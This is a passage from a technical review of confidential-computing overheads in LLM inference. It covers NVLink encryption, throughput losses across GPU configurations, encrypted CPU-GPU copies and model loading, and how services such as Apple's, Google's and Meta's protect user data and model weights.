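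Expert parallelism places different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs and sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts. Operators often combine it with data parallelism, in which every GPU has a full copy of the attention weights and computes attention for its own requests, so attention needs no all-reduce. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers, so data crosses between GPUs only at the block boundaries. Asad and Grunseid write that pipeline parallelism adds essentially no overhead in confidential mode, but they publish no test of it.

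### Hopper trusts the connection, Blackwell encrypts it

Protected PCIe, Hopper's eight-GPU mode, leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. NVIDIA confirms that it did this for speed, because the GPU's copy engines would otherwise have to encrypt all of that traffic. According to a reply in the developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, an attacker tapping NVLink would need an analyser for a proprietary connection and would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice.

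Protected PCIe also wastes hardware on mid-sized models, since a model that needs two H100s occupies all eight. Blackwell servers are more flexible. Yin and Wang divided a B300 server into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, and ran two confidential VMs side by side with two GPUs each. In one of these VMs, data copied between GPUs over NVLink moved at 510 gigabytes per second, compared with about 11 from CPU to GPU. They didn't repeat the NVLink test in normal mode, so we can't tell from it how much confidential mode slows NVLink.

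On Blackwell, the NVLink switches are outside the trusted boundary. Host software called Fabric Manager decides which GPUs the switches connect, and Yin and Wang point out that a tenant can't yet attest that software or its routing tables. Encryption should keep misrouted data unreadable, but the tenant still relies on the host to set up the connections correctly. On Hopper, according to NVIDIA, attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

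### Slower exchanges

Asad and Grunseid measured NVLink traffic between four B200s:

| Operation | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read through copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12.0% |
| Write through copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −10.9% |
| Read through compute cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18.1% |
| Write through compute cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18.3% |
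| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −15.7% |
| All-to-all (every GPU sends to every other) | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −12.8% |
| Small write, median delay | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The first four rows appear to be totals over all pairs of GPUs. The paper reports a 10% loss for both all-reduce and all-to-all, but its bandwidth figures give losses of about 16% and 13%, respectively.

At 156 instead of 185 gigabytes per second, an all-reduce takes 19% longer. What this costs depends on how much of each step the GPUs spend waiting for exchanges. If *c* is that share in normal mode and *s* is the fraction by which exchanges get longer, then:

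throughput overhead = *cs* / (1 + *cs*)

If GPUs spend 20% of their time exchanging data (*c*) and confidential mode makes that exchange take 19% longer (*s*), throughput falls by 3.7%. Even a workload that only exchanged data would lose 16%. Doubling a large batch doubles both the arithmetic and the traffic, so *c* stays about the same and the loss doesn't shrink.

Encryption may not be the only reason for the slower exchanges. Verma and Drean found that each small exchange took 10 to 15 microseconds longer in confidential mode on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, although Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink. Large transfers lost 11% of their bandwidth on Blackwell and 6% on Hopper. Verma and Drean attribute the fixed delay to work the GPU's firmware does for each exchange, and expect software to have little effect on it. But the delay is close to the extra 12 microseconds that one submission takes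 on a B200. If the delay arises when the CPU starts the exchange, a CUDA graph should remove most of it.

Confidential mode also disables multicast, which normally lets the NVLink switches add up the GPUs' partial results, saving bandwidth and leaving the GPUs free for other work. Blackwell switches receive only ciphertext in confidential mode, so the GPUs must add the results themselves. Verma and Drean write that Hopper keeps multicast because its switches are trusted, and that this is one reason for its lower overhead. However, NVIDIA (2025) lists the multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode too.

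### MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs

The most detailed test of a complete model used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 228.7 billion weights, of which 6 billion are active. Asad and Grunseid ran it on eight B200s with tensor parallelism, using the patched version of SGLang. Prompts had 1,024 tokens and answers 2,048:

| Requests at once | Normal mode (tokens/s) | Confidential mode (tokens/s) | Loss |
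|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172.7 | 176.7 | −2.3% |
| 8 | 892.1 | 895.6 | −0.4% |
| 16 | 1,702.6 | 1,644.0 | 3.4% |
| 32 | 2,571.5 | 2,449.3 | 4.8% |
| 64 | 4,169.6 | 3,942.6 | 5.4% |
| 128 | 6,041.6 | 5,717.2 | 5.4% |

The throughput loss rises with load and then levels off, whereas on one GPU it usually falls as load rises. The patches had already removed most of the fixed delay per step, but the GPUs exchange more data as batches grow. The loss levels off once computation and data traffic grow at the same rate.

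The first row also suggests that software can avoid the fixed delay per exchange. A step with one request took 5.8 milliseconds in normal mode. If each step needed 100 exchanges and confidential mode added 10 microseconds to each, throughput would fall by about 15%, but the test found no loss.

Each row is a single run, and single runs can be off by about two percentage points in either direction. The setting with 32 requests lost 4.8% here but only 1.1% in another single run. Asad and Grunseid therefore ran it five times per mode in each of two sessions, and the medians gave losses of 3.6% and 2.8%. About 3% is the best estimate for this setting. The rise from roughly zero to 5% is probably real, but a one-point difference is within the variation between runs.

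### Why do short answers lose more?

With 1,024-token prompts and 32 requests at once, the loss from confidential mode fell from 14.4% for 256-token answers to 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. Asad and Grunseid attribute the loss to the encrypted all-reduces in prefill. They argue that decode moves little data and that its transfers overlap with memory reads, so a longer answer spreads the prefill overhead over more tokens.

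Their throughput figures allow a check. To answer 32 requests with 256 tokens each, the server has to produce 8,192 tokens. That took 4.82 seconds in normal mode and 5.63 in confidential mode, or 25 milliseconds more per request. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Loss | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 256 | 14.4% | 25 ms |
| 1,024 | 512 | 10.1% | 25 ms |
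| 1,024 | 1,024 | 7.0% | 30 ms |
| 1,024 | 2,048 (repeated runs) | 2.8 to 3.6% | 23 to 30 ms |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 3.9% | 17 ms |
| 32,768 | 2,048 (16 requests at once) | −0.4% | None measurable |

The first four rows fit the explanation well, because the added time hardly depends on the length of the answer. The last two rows don't, because a prompt four times as long needs about four times as much encrypted traffic in prefill, yet the added time didn't grow. With 32,768-token prompts, it was too small to distinguish from noise. Most of the 25 milliseconds therefore seems to be a fixed delay in starting a request rather than time added per byte.

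Slow submissions may be one cause of the lost throughput, since each took about 31 microseconds on a server set up for eight confidential GPUs. If so, better software could remove some of what Asad and Grunseid call a hardware floor. They report that the GPUs were busier in confidential mode when throughput was lower, and infer that the GPUs were encrypting data rather than sitting idle. But a GPU also counts as busy while it waits for another GPU in an all-reduce.

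### Four GPUs instead of eight

On four B200s, the repeatedly tested setting lost 1.5%, about half as much as on eight. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to each all-reduce involving fewer GPUs. Each GPU also does twice as much of the arithmetic, so exchanges between GPUs take up a smaller share of the step. But the 1.5-point difference is not much larger than the remaining noise. With 256-token answers, four GPUs lost 15%, at least as much as eight did.

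Running each copy of the model on four GPUs has a much larger advantage in total output. In confidential mode, four GPUs produced 2,420 tokens per second and eight produced about 2,500. An operator with eight GPUs could therefore run two copies and produce nearly twice as much, provided there are enough requests for both. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up at least 114 of the 183 gigabytes on a B200, so one or two GPUs might be enough, but the paper doesn't test this.

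### Long prompts under tensor and expert parallelism

Two further tests by Asad and Grunseid varied the prompt length while keeping answers at 256 tokens, with 32 requests at once. MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four GPUs, with attention split over pairs of GPUs by tensor parallelism. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion weights and uses 17 billion per token, ran on eight GPUs with data parallelism for attention and expert parallelism for the rest. The added times follow from the published throughput:

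| Prompt length | MiniMax-M2.7, loss | MiniMax-M2.7, added time per request | Qwen3.5-397B, loss | Qwen3.5-397B, added time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 9.0% | 23 ms | 11.1% | 37 ms |
| 8k | 12.6% | 41 ms | 8.3% | 34 ms |
| 16k | 11.4% | 47 ms | 2.2% | 15 ms |
| 32k | 14.5% | 96 ms | 1.9% | 25 ms |

With tensor parallelism, the GPUs combine their attention results for every prompt token at every layer, so longer prompts create more encrypted traffic. The time that confidential mode added for MiniMax quadrupled as prompts grew from 4k to 32k tokens. Qwen's attention needed no such exchange, and its added time did not trend upward. Because longer prompts also gave the GPUs much more work, Qwen's few dozen added milliseconds became a smaller share of the total time.

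This is the paper's clearest sign of overhead that grows with traffic, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the parallelism method. The models, number formats and GPU counts all differ, and MiniMax also used some expert parallelism. Expert parallelism sends prompt tokens between GPUs too, so it is a little surprising that Qwen's added time didn't grow at all. Testing one model with both methods would show how much the choice matters.

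MiniMax's 14.5% loss at 32k is much larger than the near-zero loss in the eight-GPU test, mostly because the answers in that test were eight times as long. If confidential mode had added the same 96 milliseconds to each request there, the loss would have been about 5%. The remaining difference may come from the settings, because the prompt-length tests ran with overlap between steps and some CUDA graphs switched off.

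### Much larger losses without the patches

Verma and Drean tested Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on B300s with unpatched vLLM. They compared tensor parallelism over four and eight GPUs:

| Requests at once | Loss on four GPUs | Loss on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

When a model is spread over several GPUs, confidential mode reduces throughput most at low load. The loss shrinks as the server fills up, so fixed delays must cause much of it. On Blackwell, the added overhead for kernel launches was about twice as high in a VM with several GPUs as in a VM with one. There was no such increase on Hopper GPUs. Splitting the model over more GPUs made the loss larger at every load, probably because each step then involves more delays and less arithmetic per GPU.

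The patched MiniMax runs showed no measurable loss at one to eight requests. The two tests differ in model, GPU and inference program, but the size of the gap between their results suggests that with several GPUs, too, software matters more than NVLink encryption. An operator who sees a 50% loss should check the scheduler and the CUDA graphs before attributing it to the hardware.

### NVIDIA's 98%

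NVIDIA advertises that confidential inference reaches "up to 98%" of normal performance. The claim rests on the B300 benchmark of Qwen3.5-397B mentioned in the previous section, which used 1,024-token answers. The full results are:

| Requests at once | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
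| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The headline reflects the better results in this table. The average loss is 4.9% for short prompts and 2.8% for long ones, so about 96% of normal speed would be a fairer summary. With short prompts, a busy server can drop below 93%.

The rise with short prompts resembles the MiniMax result, and the lower losses with long prompts resemble the test of Qwen without tensor parallelism. NVIDIA doesn't say how it divided the model or over how many GPUs, so any explanation is a guess. The baseline also ran without SGLang's `--enable-symm-mem` option, which is meant to speed up exchanges between GPUs. An operator who normally uses that option could lose more by switching to confidential mode than the table shows.

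### What happens with still larger models?

On one GPU, a larger model loses less because its steps are longer. Under tensor parallelism, the effect of size depends on how many GPUs the model needs:

arithmetic per GPU ∝ depth × width² / number of GPUs

traffic per GPU ∝ depth × width

On a fixed number of GPUs, a wider model still has the advantage, because arithmetic grows faster with width than traffic does. But the number of weights is also proportional to depth × width², and an operator has to add GPUs to hold them. If the number of GPUs grows in proportion to the weights, the arithmetic per GPU stays the same while the traffic keeps growing. Mixture-of-experts models are worse off, because they need memory for all their weights but do arithmetic with only a few of them.

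The most effective way for an operator to limit the throughput loss is to use no more GPUs than the model needs. Compressing the weights can help, because a model at 4 bits per weight may need only half as many GPUs as at 8 bits, although compression raises the percentage loss on a single GPU. Where the software supports it, expert parallelism with data-parallel attention looks like the better choice for long prompts.

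Training exposes more of this traffic than inference does. In confidential mode, training on eight GPUs lost about 10 to 20% of its throughput in tests by Asad and Grunseid and 18 to 32% in tests by Verma and Drean.

Encrypted NVLink currently connects at most eight GPUs, so a model that needs more has to send data between servers, which is harder in confidential mode. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the encryption to 72 GPUs in one rack. That would let a very large model keep its traffic on NVLink, but splitting each layer over more GPUs would leave each one with less arithmetic to do, so exchanging data would take up a larger share of the time.

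## What happens when weights or cached data must move in and out of the GPU?

Copying data between the CPU and the GPU is usually five to ten times slower in confidential mode. This had little effect in tests where throughput fell only slightly, because the weights and KV cache stayed in GPU memory and little besides tokens and commands crossed PCIe at each step. Throughput can fall by a third or more if an operator keeps swapping models or stores weights or caches in CPU memory, and in one test it fell by 88%. Software can recover much of the lost throughput. Newer hardware could remove the bottleneck, but Linux support for it was still unfinished in 2026.

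### How fast can encrypted copies go?

The CPU has to encrypt data before it passes through a staging buffer to the GPU. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured nearly 10 gigabytes per second for large copies. Only about one CPU core per GPU does the encryption, and one core can encrypt at most 13.9 gigabytes per second. Four threads copied data to the GPU no faster than one, and 16 threads reduced the speed from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second.

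Small copies are far less efficient. The times below follow from the published speeds, assuming that the copies ran one after another:

| Size of each copy | Speed (GB/s) | Time per copy (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 | 32 |
| 64 KB | 1.86 | 35 |
| 256 KB | 4.93 | 53 |
| 1 MB | 7.21 | 145 |
| 16 MB | 9.41 | 1,780 |
| 64 MB | 9.64 | 6,960 |

A 64-kilobyte copy takes barely longer than a 4-kilobyte one, so most of the copy time is a fixed delay. Asad and Grunseid put the fixed cost of setting up the encryption at 3 to 6 microseconds, a small part of the 32 microseconds. The rest presumably goes to managing the staging buffer and starting the copy. Yin and Wang estimate a much longer setup time of about 330 microseconds per copy, but they inferred it from a profiler, and their isolated 32-byte copies took only 40 microseconds.

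Asad and Grunseid give a second, much lower speed for copies to the GPU in confidential mode, 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 in normal mode. They don't explain why this differs from their other result. Copies in the table reach 3.5 gigabytes per second somewhere between 64 and 256 kilobytes, so the second test may have moved data in small pieces. Their first confidential-mode figure is the better guide for large copies, because Yin and Wang measured 11.3 gigabytes per second on a B300 and 10.0 on an H200.

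Yin and Wang also found that copying is faster when the work is split across several CUDA contexts (a context is one program's session on the GPU). Copies within a context take turns, but separate contexts can copy at the same time. With several processes, each with its own context, the B300 reached 34.2 gigabytes per second, about 60% of its normal speed. Asad and Grunseid, who tested threads within a single context, concluded that encrypted copying scales only by adding GPUs.

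### Loading a 70-gigabyte model

The shortest possible loading time is the size of the model divided by the copy speed. At 55 gigabytes per second, 70 gigabytes take 1.3 seconds. At 10 gigabytes per second, they take 7. The result depends on whose measurement we use. The table includes an older H100 test by Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *PipeLLM*:

| Measurement | Normal speed (GB/s) | Confidential speed (GB/s) | 70 GB, normal (s) | 70 GB, confidential (s) |
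|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Tan and colleagues | 55.3 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 12.0 |
| H200, Yin and Wang | 55.3 | 10.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| B200, Asad and Grunseid, lower figure | 51.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 20.0 |
| B300, Yin and Wang, one context | 55.5 | 11.3 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| B300, Yin and Wang, several processes | 55.6 | 34.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Loading a model takes longer than copying its weights to the GPU, because the program also has to read the files from disk and arrange the weights in memory. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, about 63 gigabytes, on a B300 in confidential mode. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds, although copying that much data should take less than 6 seconds. Reading with eight threads cut the time to 57 seconds, and an existing fast loader cut it to 36. Their own loader, which spreads the copies over eight contexts, took 20 seconds, or 8.4 if it created the contexts in advance and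 closed them afterwards in the background.

The reported 34-fold slowdown in model loading compares times of 287 and 8.4 seconds. Both runs were in confidential mode, so the figure compares two loaders and doesn't show how much protection slows loading. The faster run averaged only 7.6 gigabytes per second, less than a single context can copy, so something other than encrypted copying, such as reading the files, was probably its main limit.

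Slower loading has little effect on a server that loads one model and runs it for weeks. It matters more when an operator has to add servers during a busy hour or replace one that has failed.

### Three models taking turns on one GPU

*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, a paper by researchers at the University of Murcia and IBM, tests a server that repeatedly reloads models. One 80-gigabyte H100 received requests for Llama-3.1-8B (16 gigabytes), Gemma 7B (17) and Granite 7B (27), and held one model at a time. Each run lasted 20 minutes, and each answer had 50 tokens. The researchers tried three patterns of incoming requests and several rules for when to process a batch and switch models.

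Unloading a model took at most 0.01 seconds in either mode. Loading took significantly longer in confidential mode, but the paper gives the times only in a chart. At the H100 copy speeds in the table above, moving the Llama weights would take 2.8 seconds in confidential mode instead of 0.3, and moving Granite's 4.6 instead of 0.5.

Besides the throughput loss of 31 to 41% mentioned earlier, confidential mode made more requests miss their deadlines:

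| Deadline | Requests finished in time, normal mode | Requests finished in time, confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 70% | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 85% | 70% |
| 80 seconds | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Once a model was in GPU memory, the server processed requests equally fast in both modes, so the extra loading time must have caused nearly all of the loss. The test is also an unfavourable case for confidential mode, because the GPU has little work to do between swaps when answers are 50 tokens long. The three models take up 60 gigabytes in total, so an operator could avoid swapping by keeping all three on the H100, but would have to use smaller batches.

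### Weights and caches that don't fit

Swapping is harder to avoid if a single model is too large for the GPU. Tan and colleagues ran OPT-66B, an older model with 132 gigabytes of weights, on an 80-gigabyte H100. They used FlexGen, an inference program that keeps some layers in CPU memory and copies them to the GPU when needed. They also tested a compressed model with 175 billion weights. Across these tests, confidential mode cut throughput by 82.8 to 88.2%. Copy speed dropped by 89%, so the GPU must have spent most of its time waiting for weights.

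The KV cache can cause the same problem even when the weights fit. OPT-30B fills 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes. When many requests arrive at once, vLLM runs out of GPU memory, pauses some requests and moves their caches to CPU memory. Confidential mode then reduced performance by 33.3 to 52.8%, which Tan and colleagues describe as throughput in one place and latency in another. With the smaller OPT-13B, which leaves more room for caches, the loss was 15.3 to 23.6% on one set of prompts and under 8% on another. At low request rates, performance was about the same with and without confidential mode, since vLLM rarely had to move caches.

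### Encrypting data before the GPU requests it

PipeLLM, the system that Tan and colleagues built, takes encryption out of the waiting time. It works underneath unmodified inference programs and prepares data for the GPU in four steps:

1. **Predict:** PipeLLM recognises swaps by their size, since they usually exceed 128 kilobytes and other copies are usually under 8. It then looks for a pattern. FlexGen reloads layers in a fixed order, and vLLM usually brings back the most recently paused request first.
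2. **Encrypt:** While the GPU is still computing, the CPU encrypts the data that the GPU will probably need next. The ciphertext stays in the VM's private memory for now.
3. **Check:** PipeLLM write-protects the original data. If the program tries to change it, the processor raises a fault, and PipeLLM knows that the ciphertext is out of date.
4. **Send:** When the program requests the copy, PipeLLM confirms that the prediction was right and sends the ciphertext.

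The encryption counter complicates this, because the CPU and GPU both raise it by one with every copy. Suppose the counter is at 100, and PipeLLM encrypts a layer for count 105 to leave room for small copies before it. If three small copies occur, the counter reaches 103, and PipeLLM sends two one-byte dummy messages to bring it to 105. If six occur, the counter has passed 105, and PipeLLM has to encrypt the layer again.

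PipeLLM cut the loss from swapping weights to less than 19.6% and the loss from swapping OPT-30B's caches to between 5.2% and 14.2%. Some loss remained because even data encrypted in advance reached the GPU at no more than 40 gigabytes per second. PipeLLM's predictions for vLLM were almost always right, but when the researchers made every predicted order wrong, performance dropped by only 8.3%.

A host that notices the dummy messages can tell that the server is swapping and how often predictions fail. Tan and colleagues say the security implications of this leak are unclear. They also considered encrypting unchanged weights once and reusing the ciphertext. That would be faster still, but the host could recognise repeated data and might be able to replay old messages. Doing this safely would require changes to the GPU.

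### Is a stored KV cache still worth reloading?

Suppose a doctor asks a question about a long patient record, then asks another an hour later. If the server has moved the record's KV cache to CPU memory by then, it can either copy the cache back to the GPU or process the whole record again.

*Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives an example without confidential mode. Llama-3.1-405B's cache for a 65,000-token document is 33 gigabytes and takes about half a second to copy over PCIe. At 10 gigabytes per second, copying it would take 3.3 seconds. Processing the document again would take at least 26 seconds on one H100, based on the paper's figures for computing speed. A model this large needs several GPUs, which would shorten both times, but reloading is still much faster than reprocessing, even in confidential mode.

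For a small model, the choice between reloading and recomputing is less clear. Llama-3.1-8B stores about 131 kilobytes per token, which takes 13 microseconds to copy at 10 gigabytes per second. Recomputing a token takes about 8 microseconds at the H100's maximum speed, and perhaps twice that in practice. An operator who reloads a small model's caches in normal mode may therefore gain little by doing so in confidential mode, except with very long texts, where attention makes recomputing slower.

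Yin and Wang tested reloading with Qwen2.5-3B on a B300. Confidential mode raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Switching off async scheduling cut it to 413, so most of the delay came from scheduling. It is unclear how much time the copying itself added. They report that each request restored 1.1 gibibytes, which should take about 80 milliseconds longer in confidential mode, but only 8 milliseconds of the delay remained with async scheduling off. Either the copying overlapped with other work or the server moved less data than they reported.

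Copying less of the cache to CPU memory also helps. In one configuration, vLLM copied out gigabytes of cache but read back only megabytes. Yin and Wang set vLLM, running on an RTX PRO 6000 in confidential mode, to store only blocks that had appeared at least twice. This reduced the data copied out from 2.3 gibibytes to 2.3 megabytes and the wait for the first token from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

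### Splitting prefill and decode between servers

Large services often run prefill and decode on different GPUs, because prefill needs computing power and decode needs fast memory. As *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) explains, the KV cache from prefill then has to reach the decode GPU before the answer can begin. Transfers between servers usually use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU's memory.

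Confidential mode blocks this shortcut. Asad and Grunseid describe how the cache instead goes from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to the second CPU, and then to the second GPU. Both PCIe transfers use the slow encrypted path, and the VM must also protect the data on the network.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this set-up in confidential mode. For the 33-gigabyte cache, each PCIe transfer would take about 3.3 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second. Moving the cache from end to end would take at least 3.3 seconds if the stages overlap perfectly, and more than 6.6 seconds if they run one after another. A direct transfer over a 400-gigabit network would take about 0.7 seconds.

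An operator can avoid the detour by splitting prefill and decode between GPUs in the same confidential VM. At the 510 gigabytes per second that Yin and Wang measured over encrypted NVLink, transferring the same cache would take about 65 milliseconds. But the operator has to make sure that NVLink is in use. When Yin and Wang disabled it, the communication software fell back to a path that ran at about 10 megabytes per second. At that speed, the transfer would take 55 minutes.

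### Giving the GPU direct access to the VM's memory

The proposed remedy, Trusted I/O, described earlier, would let a verified GPU use the VM's private memory without staging buffers. It relies on the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), an industry standard for PCIe devices. Intel's CPU-side version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO.

The operating system has to support this too. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, a set of proposed Linux changes for AMD processors, lists four phases of that work:

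| Phase | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hardware encryption of the PCIe connection |
| 2 | A way to lock the device's configuration so that the VM can inspect and accept it |
| 3 | Direct access between the device and the VM's private memory |
| 4 | Device certificates and measurements for attestation |

Copies can bypass the staging buffer only after phase 3. Linux 6.19 included phase 1 for AMD, but the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* describes the release's support for TDISP itself as a skeleton. Kardashevskiy's phase 2 changes followed in late February 2026. Intel was further behind. In March, Xu (2026) was still proposing the phase 1 changes in another *PCI/TSM* series. In September, Intel published a draft of a new, simpler software interface for TDX Connect and asked for comments.

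In 2025, Intel announced that its Xeon 6 processors already supported TDX Connect and that NVIDIA planned to support the same method on Blackwell, though SecurityWeek noted that there was no date for NVIDIA's support. The reference design from Intel and NVIDIA still uses staging buffers for the H100, H200, B200 and B300, according to IN2P3's *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration*. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support wasn't yet shipping for their system.

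No measurements of a GPU using TDISP seem to be public. If the encryption keeps up with PCIe, a 70-gigabyte model would again load in little more than a second. Tan and colleagues doubt that the encryption will always keep up, because a typical server has two CPUs and eight GPUs, which could together demand more than 400 gigabytes per second. Restoring direct transfers between servers would also require network cards that support TDISP.

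## Who runs confidential inference, and what does it cost in money?

Apple, Google and Meta use confidential inference for some of their own AI features. Other companies rent out confidential GPUs or sell access to open models that run on them. Model developers can also use it to hide their weights from a machine's owner, but that use is less mature. On a busy server, losing 3% of throughput raises the cost of each token by about 3%, while losing 35% raises it by more than 50%.

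### Five services compared

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It originally ran only on Apple chips. Since June 2026, new features also run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. InfoQ (2026) reports that the version on Apple chips continues to run.

Google introduced Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, in November 2025. Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests replies. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) reports that Private Processing also powers Incognito Chat, which Meta began rolling out in May. According to heise online's *WhatsApp introduces "Incognito Chat" for private Meta AI conversations*, Incognito Chat uses Meta's flagship model, whereas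 earlier features used smaller models.

The other two services are for businesses. Microsoft's Azure cloud rents out confidential VMs with H100s, and Canonical offers its Ubuntu operating system for them. Privatemode, from Edgeless Systems, sells access to open-weight models and was still adding integrations in August 2026.

All five services require trust in the chip makers and in whoever guards the data centre. They differ on the following points:

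| Service | Who is kept out | Hardware | What outsiders can check | What else users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple and, in its data centres, Google | Apple chips; on Google Cloud, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Intel CPUs with TDX | All programs, plus live test machines | Apple's approval of each software version |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google | Google TPUs, AMD CPUs | Hashes of the server programs, summary of an outside audit | Google's internal checks |
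| Meta Private Processing | Meta and WhatsApp | NVIDIA H100, AMD CPUs with SEV-SNP | Programs, for eligible researchers; a log kept by Cloudflare | Models and system prompts that Meta keeps private |
| Azure confidential GPUs | Microsoft | NVIDIA H100, AMD CPUs with SEV-SNP | CPU and GPU attestation | Closed Microsoft code inside the VM |
| Privatemode | Edgeless Systems and its cloud provider | NVIDIA H100, Intel and AMD CPUs | Source code, reproducible builds, attestation | Whoever reviews the code |

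On Azure, the hospital would choose its own inference program and arrange the checks itself. With Privatemode, a small program on the hospital's side checks the service and encrypts each prompt before sending it. According to a product listing, G2's *Privatemode AI*, the code is public and the builds are reproducible.

### Keeping a company out of its own service

Apple, Google and Meta write the software that handles the data they promise not to read. Even if that software is sound, a dishonest employee could try to send one person's requests to a machine the employee has already broken into.

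Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated in October 2026) describes how the system keeps Meta's servers from knowing whose request they are assigning to a machine. The phone first obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it runs WhatsApp without identifying the user. Another company's relay then forwards the encrypted request and hides the phone's internet address. Google also uses outside relays and anonymous tokens.

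Before sending any messages, the phone checks that the machine's software appears in Cloudflare's log. Meta can't secretly run an unlogged version, but outsiders see only hashes of Meta's models and system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Outsiders therefore can't read the instructions for what the model includes in its web search queries, which leave the protected VM in plaintext. Each user prompt can trigger up to five queries of 100 characters each. Users can see the queries afterwards or turn web search off.

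Google disclosed less when it launched its service. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system in which the user's device checks only the first server, which then checks the others against reference values that Google keeps internally. Google publishes hashes of the programs and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. Google describes its TPU protection as comparable to a typical TEE.

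Apple promises the most access. It says it will publish every program and let researchers test live machines. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google made the host software open source. But Apple planned to phase in the full protections on Google Cloud over the summer of 2026, so the service began before all of them were in place.

Apple and Meta also limit the damage from stolen attestation keys. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the service. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers, so an attacker with only a stolen Intel key should fail the check. Meta logs the identities of its authorised CPUs, so a key stolen from any other CPU shouldn't work. Neither method stops someone from tampering with an authorised machine.

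### What an audit of Meta's system found

The security company Trail of Bits examined Private Processing before its launch and found 28 issues, eight of them severe. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four in detail:

- **Unmeasured settings:** The VM loaded some settings after the hardware had measured its software. A Meta insider could have used them to load a malicious program, and attestation would still have succeeded.
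- **Fake devices:** The hypervisor could describe non-existent hardware to the VM, which would then give these "devices" access to protected memory.
- **False firmware versions:** The phone trusted the version number in the CPU's report without comparing it with AMD's certificate, so compromised firmware could claim to be up to date.
- **Reusable reports:** The report contained no nonce. Someone who broke into one VM could copy its report and keys, then impersonate it indefinitely.

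None of these flaws required breaking the chip's encryption. Meta fully fixed 16 issues before launch, partly fixed four, and deliberately left eight minor ones unfixed.

To stop attestation reports from being reused, Meta's system ties each one to the phone's nonce and the server's public key. This may still allow relay attacks, which Sardar and colleagues found on combinations of this kind. Trail of Bits recommends using a value derived from the handshake instead.

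Meta also accepts some hardware risks. It acknowledges that the H100's memory and NVLink traffic are unencrypted, but considers both hard to tap. The NVLink risk may have grown with the private chat feature, since a flagship model probably needs several GPUs. Meta says it is considering hardware that encrypts NVLink, such as Blackwell.

### Secret weights on someone else's machine

A developer that runs a closed model on a customer's or cloud provider's hardware has to protect the weights as well as the data. The research organisation RAND (2024) defines five security levels for model weights. The fourth should stop most operations by leading state-sponsored hackers, and RAND calls for confidential computing at this level where it is available. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much of what this level requires, but many independently named confidential computing as an important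 next step. In mid-2024, RAND judged that confidential computing was not yet ready for production.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND's conditions require the TEE to resist physical attacks, generate and store the key that encrypts the weights, and run only audited and signed code. The interposer attacks described earlier showed that current server CPUs don't fully meet the first condition.

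RAND's fifth security level is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND considered it impossible to reach in 2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since proposed a standard for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

Some closed models already run on confidential hardware. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes Model Vault Encrypted, a service in which the cloud operator can't read the memory of the VM that runs the model, which should protect the weights as well as the prompts. Apple also runs its own closed models on another company's machines, through its service on Google Cloud. But Apple built those models with Google's technology, and its announcement is about protecting user data.

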